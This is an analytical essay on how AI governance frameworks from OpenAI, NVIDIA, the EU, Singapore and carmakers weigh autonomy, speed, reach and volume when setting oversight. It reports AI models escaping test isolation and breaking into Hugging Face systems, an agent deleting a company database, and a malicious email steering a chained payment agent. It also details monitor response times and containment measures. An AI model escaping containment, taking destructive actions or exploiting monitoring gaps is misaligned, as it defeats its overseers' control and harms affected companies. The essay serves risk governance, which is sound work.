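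OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and interpreted it as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and said that it had complied with the framework. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's reading. A model that is good at finding security flaws but loses track of its goal after a few steps is unlikely to carry out a long attack by itself. It could still help a human attacker, but safeguards against misuse are meant to deal with that. If the factors are separate, it makes sense for some safeguards to depend on a combination of them.

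But that reading makes a safeguard depend on autonomy, which the developer cannot measure well. OpenAI could require the protections unless it had shown that autonomy was low, or only once it had shown that autonomy was high. If the tests are too weak to show either, only the first rule would require the protections, so it is safer when the possible harm is severe. Low autonomy over long tasks is also only partial protection, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a company's database in nine seconds with a single request.

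Customers can also increase a model's autonomy. A program that restarts the model whenever it stops, and restates its goal, could let it work for much longer than it did in the developer's tests. A judgement made at release may therefore not hold for the agents people later build.

OpenAI and its critics could disagree because readers had to work out whether one condition depended on another, and because one of the two conditions had no defined level. Anthropic's misalignment threshold also requires several conditions at once, but it lists them in one place. The dispute therefore does not show that policies should avoid combining factors.

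### OpenAI's new rules for training and testing

OpenAI's definition of the Critical level includes autonomy. A model can qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI used this wording in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. A model that needed a person to plan each stage would not meet this test, even if it were just as skilled at each stage.

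OpenAI slowed work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, the previous month, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

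On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the revision will bring safeguards together across training and deployment and take better account of the environments in which models operate. The announcement included no new thresholds, but it described rules that OpenAI had already begun to apply.

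The original framework focused on what a model could do for the people who used it. The new rules also cover what a model can reach while OpenAI is still training and testing it. Any work that runs code written by a model now needs stronger isolation. OpenAI has also designed its network controls so that breaking into one service does not, by itself, give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. These measures set hard limits on what a model can do, whether or not it intends harm.

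OpenAI's monitoring requirements depend on a model's capability and its use of tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Previously, OpenAI focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and other runs with tools. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved in the break-in because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Any capability threshold can fail this way, because a developer that underestimates a model may not apply the safeguards it needs.

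In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

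In the slowest case, the activity would therefore continue for an hour after the system first detected something. The ten agents in the earlier example would take 6,000 actions in that hour. This may be soon enough to interrupt a long attack, but it is much too slow for a harm like the PocketOS deletion, which only the isolation could prevent.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Monitoring 100 agents therefore costs about ten times as much as monitoring ten. That is expensive, but a company can buy more computing power far more easily than it can find thousands of attentive reviewers.

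A later outline, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges safeguards by where a model is running. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model in isolated environments. When staff begin using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the concern is misuse and misalignment "at scale". The model's abilities may stay much the same throughout, but its connections and the number of copies change at each stage, and so does the form of oversight.

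### NVIDIA's two sets of scores

The chip company NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, scores autonomy separately in its frontier AI risk assessment. The first stage rates a model from 1 to 5 on each of its use case, capability and level of autonomy. The highest of the three scores determines the model's risk category.

A robotics use scores 3, while an agent that works without supervision scores 5. Because the highest score determines the overall result, a robot with low scores for capability and autonomy would get 3. The research agent in the sealed test environment would get 5 for its autonomy, even though it could do far less harm than a heavy robot arm. Taking the highest score does at least prevent a low score on one attribute from cancelling out a high score on another.

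NVIDIA does not score physical reach separately and counts it only through the use case, so two robots could both receive a score of 3 even if one weighs 10 kg and the other a tonne. The first stage does not include speed. The fixed-rule trading program would score low on autonomy and would reach a high category only if NVIDIA considered its use or capability risky.

A second, more detailed stage assesses particular harms by multiplying scores for likelihood, severity and observability, up to a maximum of 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Severity includes how quickly the harm develops. A high observability score must mean that the harm is hard to notice, since it raises the overall score.

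Suppose a harm scores 2 for likelihood, 3 for severity and 2 for observability, which gives 12 when multiplied. If the harm developed so quickly that its severity rose to 4, the product would be 16. The second stage therefore includes part of what the first omits and is closer to measuring consequences directly.

Speed of onset is different from volume. Ten copies of an agent could cause ten times as many errors without any single error developing faster. The increase would have to be recorded as a higher likelihood, and it may not change the score on a four-point scale. Combining speed with severity also hides whether people would have time to respond, since a severe harm that develops over a week could get the same severity score as a less severe one that develops in a second.

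### Risk sources in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates the factors in the most detail. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and lists risk sources for developers to consider.

The list distinguishes what a model can do from the circumstances in which it runs. The abilities include operating autonomously, using tools, automating AI research and controlling physical systems. The circumstances include access to tools, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. A model that could control a power station but has no connection to one would therefore have the first kind of risk source but not the second.

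The code lists speed and volume under scalability, giving rapid operation, high-volume processing and running many copies in parallel as examples. It also notes that more computing power can let a model work faster. Elsewhere, it describes a risk as more serious if it can develop faster than people can respond or if the harm is hard to reverse.

The code also lists the level of human oversight as a risk source and gives a model's degree of autonomy as an example. Some definitions of autonomy have the same overlap. But the code also lists the ability to operate autonomously, so a developer can record separately that a model can work alone and that people have allowed it to.

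The code lists factors without giving them weights, and listing a factor does not determine what a developer must do about it. Developers must define their risk levels in terms of capabilities, but other measures are optional. A developer could record that a model will run in thousands of copies connected to physical equipment and still set its safeguards by a capability threshold that includes neither fact.

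## Combining the factors into one requirement

The EU's code requires developers to consider many factors but does not specify how to combine them. A regulator or company needs a rule for turning separate scores into one requirement, and the choice of rule can affect that requirement as much as the scores do.

### Five rules and four systems

Suppose an assessor scores four invented systems from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for autonomy, speed and physical reach. A coding agent works without approvals inside a sandbox. A trading program follows fixed rules and sends thousands of orders a second. A laboratory robot handles dangerous chemicals while a technician guides it remotely. The fourth system is a company's fleet of driverless cars.

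The assessor could combine the scores in at least five ways:

1. Use the highest of the three scores.
2. Take their average.
3. Multiply them together.
4. Add oversight only if all three are high, here 3 or more.
5. Give each factor its own trigger, so that a score of 4 or more calls for a control designed for that factor.

| System | Autonomy, speed, reach | Highest | Average | Product | All 3 or more? | Separate triggers |
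|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed coding agent | 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 15 | No | Autonomy |
| Trading program | 1, 5, 2 | 5 | 2.7 | 10 | No | Speed |
| Remotely guided laboratory robot | 2, 1, 5 | 5 | 2.7 | 10 | No | Reach |
| Driverless fleet | 5, 4, 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 100 | Yes | All three |

Taking the highest score, as NVIDIA does in the first stage of its risk assessment, gives all four systems the same rating. This rule is cautious but doesn't help in choosing controls. Once any score reaches 5, the other scores no longer affect the rating, so the laboratory robot would keep the same rating even if it became fast and fully autonomous.

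The average lets low scores cancel out high ones. The trading program and the robot get the same average, though one needs limits on its orders and the other on its movements. Both also rank below the coding agent, which could do the least harm of the four. Adding more factors can make this worse. If the assessor added a fourth factor on which the robot scored 1, the robot's average would fall from 2.7 to 2.25 without the robot becoming any safer.

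The product gives the same order here. Like the formula for expected harm, it multiplies its factors, but that formula uses real quantities such as actions per hour, whereas the scores are only grades. The trading program may take a million actions for each one the robot takes, yet its speed score is only five times as high. The numbers attached to the grades are also arbitrary. If the top grade for reach were worth 10 points instead of 5, the robot's product would be 20, which is higher than the coding agent's.

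If extra oversight requires every score to be high, only the fleet gets it. This makes sense for a safeguard against a danger that arises only when all the factors are present, which was roughly OpenAI's argument in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. As a general rule it would be reckless, because the trading program would get no extra oversight, even though Knight Capital lost $460 million through a router with almost no autonomy.

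Separate triggers lead to different controls for each system. The coding agent would need tests to confirm that its sandbox contains it, and a review of its code before anyone uses it. The trading program would need order limits and an automatic halt, and the robot would need force limits and a barrier. The fleet would need controls of all three kinds. Separate triggers also require fewer assumptions than the other rules. Averaging requires assuming that a 4 for speed is equal to a 4 for reach, whereas separate triggers require only a sensible cut-off for each factor.

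### The car industry's three factors

Carmakers already combine three factors into one rating. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, grades each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly a crash could injure people. Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm.

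The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), ranging from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The level determines how rigorous the engineering must be, for instance whether a component needs a backup. Hazards below A need only the company's ordinary quality management (QM). By contrast, Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes the levels in the general industrial standard IEC 61508 as one-dimensional because they involve only the probability of failure.

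Each cell of this table gives the ratings for C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult or impossible to control), in that order.

| Exposure | S1: light or moderate injuries | S2: severe injuries, survival probable | S3: survival uncertain, or fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2: low | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
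| E3: medium | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4: high | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

If the three class numbers add up to 7, the rating is A, and each further point raises it by one letter, up to D at 10. Adding the class numbers is reasonable if each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a similar amount, because the numbers then act like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities. Each factor also has a class 0, such as "no injuries", but the table leaves it out, so the sum doesn't apply and a harmless fault gets no letter however common it is.

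*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the standard to a feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. One hazard is that the feature steers too little and the car leaves the lane or the road. At 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the car could hit a solid object and kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions, so the exposure is E4. A driver who has stopped paying attention would find it difficult or impossible to recover, so the controllability is C3. These add up to 10, which gives a rating of D.

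The same hazard is rated only B if a Level 2 driver is paying attention. With severity and exposure unchanged, that corresponds to C1. The rating is D, two letters higher, for an inattentive Level 2 driver and for every level from 3 to 5. Another hazard, in which the feature steers too far, is rated D at all levels, even with an attentive driver.

The automation level affects these ratings only through controllability. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to grade controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They assumed C3 because cars at those levels may have no steering wheel or pedals.

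### How well the car factors fit

Severity covers much of what physical reach measures. Controllability is part of the chance of stopping an error, which depends on both autonomy and speed. Exposure differs from volume because it measures how often a vehicle is in a given situation, not how many vehicles share the same software, so a fault gets the same rating in one car as in 4,000. The severity scale has a similar limit, because its top class covers crashes that kill one person as well as those that kill 50.

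An assessor rates the danger assuming that the fault occurs, so the chance of the fault is not one of the three factors. The rating then determines how hard engineers must work to make the fault unlikely. This approach is attractive for AI agents, whose error rates are hard to predict, because an assessor could decide how reliable an agent needs to be before anyone knows how reliable it is.

The factors are not independent. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, rated the hazard of a bus accelerating too much as C for adaptive cruise control, which could cause the bus to hit a pedestrian at more than 30 mph (48 km/h), but only A for automated parking. Low speed makes a collision less severe and gives the driver more time to react, so it improves two scores without being double counted.

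Adding the grades also lets a good driver offset a dangerous vehicle. Buses tended to have higher severity and exposure ratings than cars where pedestrians and cyclists were involved, but their trained drivers improved their controllability ratings. For example, a hazard rated S3, E4 and C2 gets an overall rating of C. If the operator removes the driver, controllability becomes C3 and the overall rating rises to D. In their bus study, Becker and colleagues warn that the benefit of a trained driver may not hold at Levels 4 and 5.

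A single letter works here partly because it sets only how rigorous the engineering must be, not which control to use. The lane-centering study describes two broad designs. A fail-safe system detects a fault and moves to a safe state, often by handing control back to the driver. A fail-operational system has enough backups to keep steering after a first fault. Two hazards could both be rated D and still need different designs, because handing back control doesn't help when nobody is in the driver's seat.

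In practice, ISO 26262 adds the grades within each driving situation, takes the worst result across all situations, and sets a separate safety goal for each hazard. An AI regulator could copy this structure by using a combined rating to decide how strong the evidence for a control must be, and choosing the control based on how the harm would happen.

### Singapore's lists of risk factors

Singapore's framework for AI agents, now at version 1.5, starts from likelihood and impact. IMDA lists autonomy under likelihood, along with task complexity and the use of agents from outside suppliers. Under impact it lists the scope of the agent's actions, their reversibility, access to sensitive data, and how much error the field can tolerate.

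Speed and volume are on neither list. A separate passage describes them as factors that can increase the other risks, because an agent may act faster than any oversight can detect and prevent harm. This fits the formula for expected harm, in which speed affects both the number of errors and the chance of stopping each one. But an assessor who uses only the two lists would leave speed out.

Access to external systems is defensibly on both lists, because an agent that reads the open web is easier to trick, which raises likelihood, and an agent that sends data to outsiders can leak it, which raises impact. "System complexity" is harder to separate from the other factors because, according to IMDA, it can arise from a combination of them, such as complex tasks with greater autonomy. Listing it draws attention to interactions between factors, but an assessor who added up the scores would count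 autonomy twice.

The framework's lists come with no weights or formula. Instead, it suggests that companies give an agent only the tools and data it needs, restrict its autonomy with a fixed procedure where the task allows, and limit its area of impact by running risky work in a contained environment and preparing to take the agent offline. These limits resemble separate triggers without thresholds, but the framework suggests no matching limit for speed.

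Whether an agent needs approval depends on the action. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for unusual ones such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. So an agent that follows a strict procedure would still need approval to delete data permanently, while a more autonomous agent might not need approval to read a file.

Companies in the framework's case studies combine factors in different ways. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency that take account of an agent's permissions, the data it can use and how much people oversee it. Agents at low levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the highest levels also need software that enforces the company's rules while the agent runs. A single scale is easy for a large company to administer, but the level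 alone does not show whether an agent reached it through broad permissions or light supervision.

### Dayos's three questions

The automation company Dayos assesses types of work instead of whole agents. Before it let an agent handle IT support tickets, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

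| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity | Reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low | Full | Act once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate | Partial | Diagnose, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 3 | 10% | High | Limited | Nothing |

Dayos treats autonomy as a setting to choose once the consequences are clear. The answers to the questions determine how much autonomy the agent gets, so autonomy is not one of the questions. This avoids the circularity of setting oversight by autonomy when autonomy depends on oversight. It also allows the same agent to have three different levels of autonomy on the same day.

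The tiers save reviewers time. Suppose the company receives 1,000 tickets a week and an engineer needs five minutes to review each one. Approving the 300 tickets in Tier 2 takes 25 hours. Approving those in Tier 1 as well would take another 50 hours, mostly on tasks that are easy to undo, such as password resets.

Severity and reversibility concern the harm, while the feasibility of review concerns whether one kind of oversight could work. If a serious action happens too fast for anyone to review, requiring approval achieves nothing unless the company also slows the action down. Otherwise, the company would need to set a hard limit or keep the agent away from the task, as Dayos does with Tier 3.

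Three grades each for severity and reversibility allow nine combinations, but the table covers only three. Sending a customer a slightly wrong email, for example, is low in severity but cannot be undone. A company could put such actions in the tier for their worse score, which would be cautious but could require approval for many trivial emails.

There is little evidence that the system works. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs by replacing its old ticketing software, but gives no error rates for the agent. The method also depends on classifying each ticket correctly. If the agent mistakes a request to change security permissions for a routine access request, it could act on a Tier 3 ticket under Tier 1 rules.

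### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists autonomy alongside risk and context of use. The Act's definition of risk includes the probability of harm, which autonomy can raise, so autonomy could count twice, once as part of risk and once on its own.

But the article involves no arithmetic, and it may mention autonomy only to make sure that people consider it. On a more useful reading, the risk determines how much oversight a system needs, while its autonomy and context of use help determine which kind. The wording allows but does not require this reading.

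The article then requires that the people overseeing a system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, override it and stop it. All of these depend on a person having time to think. For a very fast system, an earlier paragraph of the article is more important. It allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system itself, which could include a cap on actions per second.

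Article 14 also contains one clear separate trigger, which depends on a system's purpose, whatever its level of autonomy. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

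These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An amendment that came into force on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. Until those standards exist, companies have little official guidance on how to weigh the factors in Article 14.

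It is also unclear how an authority would check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an experiment can show that a typical supervisor notices a fault and presses the button in time. Given the cost, authorities might reserve experiments for systems whose speed or reach leaves little room for a late response.

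### Profiles without a total

Some researchers prefer to keep the scores separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile with four scores: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity (how many subgoals it can plan and balance) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). Each scale runs from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
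| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. Adding up the scores would also hide a difference, because Claude would get 13 and the Waymo car 14, although only the car can run someone over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that each score should inform a different part of governance instead of being added to the others. Autonomy would guide monitoring and the power to override, while efficacy would guide safety requirements and impact assessments. Goal complexity would affect how testers check that the system is pursuing the right aims, and generality would help determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

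The researchers do combine two properties within efficacy, which depends on how much a system can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. For all other systems, each step up the grid on either property adds one point. A system with complete control of a simulation gets a 3, the same as a physical robot with very limited powers. This is a smaller version of the problem with averages, because wide powers in a harmless place offset the lack of physical effects. They present the grid as a rough guide and accept that the weights may need to change.

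They come closer to a joint condition when they discuss full autonomy, which they consider undesirable unless the system's effects are fully contained, its aims are reliably aligned with people's, and its abilities are significantly limited. An assessor could not reach that conclusion from the autonomy score alone.

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, score a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions: how loosely people have specified its behaviour, how well it adapts, the breadth and the depth of what it does, how varied and how changeable its surroundings are, and how independent it is of human intervention and of human oversight. They criticise single scales of autonomy for forcing different characteristics into the same level, and give none of their own dimensions priority.

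The eight scores appear on a radar chart, which has one axis for each dimension and a line joining the scores. The shape makes it easy to see how two systems differ, but its size can mislead. The area depends on the products of neighbouring scores, so anyone who judges a system by it is combining the scores with a rule that nobody chose. For a system that scored 5 on four dimensions and 0 on the others, the shape would have a sizeable area if the high scores were next to one another and none if they alternated with the zeros.

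Porter and colleagues distinguish INSYTE, which is meant to classify systems, from frameworks that classify them by risk. Its dimensions don't include how fast a system acts, how many copies of it there are or how severe the harm could be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also leave speed out of their scores. A framework can therefore have many dimensions and still omit some that matter for oversight.

### Arguments for keeping the factors apart

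Separate assessment makes it easier to choose a control that works. A combined score also lets companies avoid a requirement by lowering whichever factor is easiest to change. Suppose a regulator required a licence for any system whose scores multiply to 10 or more. The owner of the laboratory robot could have the technician guide every movement, which would lower its autonomy from 2 to 1 and its product from 10 to 5. The robot would no longer need a licence, though it would handle the same dangerous chemicals. With separate triggers, its reach score of 5 would still require a barrier.

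Separate scores also show what has changed. If a developer connects the sandboxed coding agent to a company's live servers, the agent's physical reach might rise from 1 to 4. Its highest score was already 5, so the highest-score rule would add no requirements, but a separate trigger for reach would require new limits on what the agent can access.

Requiring a score for each factor makes an assessor less likely to forget one. This matters most for speed and volume, which many frameworks and permission systems leave out. The factors also don't always rise together in practice. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, autonomy varied widely while most risk scores stayed low, so one score would have been a poor guide to the other.

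### Arguments against

The most obvious drawback is complexity. Three factors with five grades each allow 125 combinations, and INSYTE's eight dimensions with six grades each allow about 1.7 million. Nobody could write a rule for every one. With separate triggers, a company would only have to answer three yes-or-no questions, which even a small one could probably manage. But it would still need to know the right controls for each factor. With a single ladder like MSD's, it would only need to find its level and follow the steps.

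Scoring may also be unreliable. If an assessor grades each factor correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three grades will be correct only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The car industry still has this problem after years of practice. *What is ASIL*, by the software company Synopsys, notes that the ratings rely on words like "usually", which could mean 60% of the time or 90%. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and worked results to make ratings more consistent. But the bus study found that SAE's guidance often gives a range of ratings for a hazard, and that most carmakers keep their own ratings private for competitive and liability reasons.

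A combined score has the same difficulty, because someone still has to judge the factors behind it. But separate triggers can make small errors matter more. Scoring one factor 3 instead of 4 changes an average of the three by a third of a point, but it can switch off a separate trigger. A regulator could reduce these errors by setting the speed trigger in actions per hour and basing part of the reach trigger on a machine's mass and top speed. Autonomy has no such unit, so its trigger would remain the least reliable.

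Double counting is mainly a problem for rules that add or multiply scores. If autonomy has already raised the estimated probability of harm, multiplying by an autonomy score as well exaggerates the risk. Separate triggers don't combine scores, but they can still duplicate work. A system that is fast and autonomous might have to satisfy two rules that require nearly the same log. Regulators could avoid this by letting one control satisfy several triggers if it addresses the problem behind each one.

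Missing interactions between the factors is a more serious weakness. A group of delivery robots that scores 3 on every factor would set off none of the triggers, which start at 4, yet its product of 27 is higher than that of any system in the table except the driverless fleet. The robots choose some of their own routes, act fairly often and could injure someone, and each of these makes the others harder to supervise. A simple remedy is to add a joint trigger that requires a safety case for the whole operation when a system scores at least 3 on every factor. A rule that applies only when all scores are high is dangerous as the only test, but it works well alongside the others.

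Companies might also split a system to keep each part below a threshold. The driverless fleet could become driving software that scores 5, 4 and 1, and vehicles that score 1, 4 and 5. A rule that applied only when all three scores were high would cover neither part. Separate triggers would be harder to avoid this way, since the software would still need controls for autonomy and the vehicles would still need controls for reach.

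Volume is easier to hide, because an operator can split the work among accounts. Ten accounts that each take 600 actions an hour would stay under a limit of 1,000, though they take 6,000 together. A regulator would have to count all the copies that one operator runs. Car safety analysts could similarly lower a rating by dividing a common driving situation into many rare ones. With severity S3 and controllability C3, cutting the exposure from E4 to E2 lowers the rating from D to B. ISO 26262 therefore requires analysts to define situations broadly enough that they don't lower the rating inappropriately.

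A ban on splitting would do harm, however, because dividing a system can make it safer. In its advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles over one with unrestricted access. An agent that reads customers' emails, for example, does not need the power to make payments. But if it can instruct a second agent to pay, a malicious email could still trigger payments that empty the account. Assessors should therefore score parts together whenever a mistake or a malicious instruction can pass from one to another, and separately only when something outside the agents' control prevents this.
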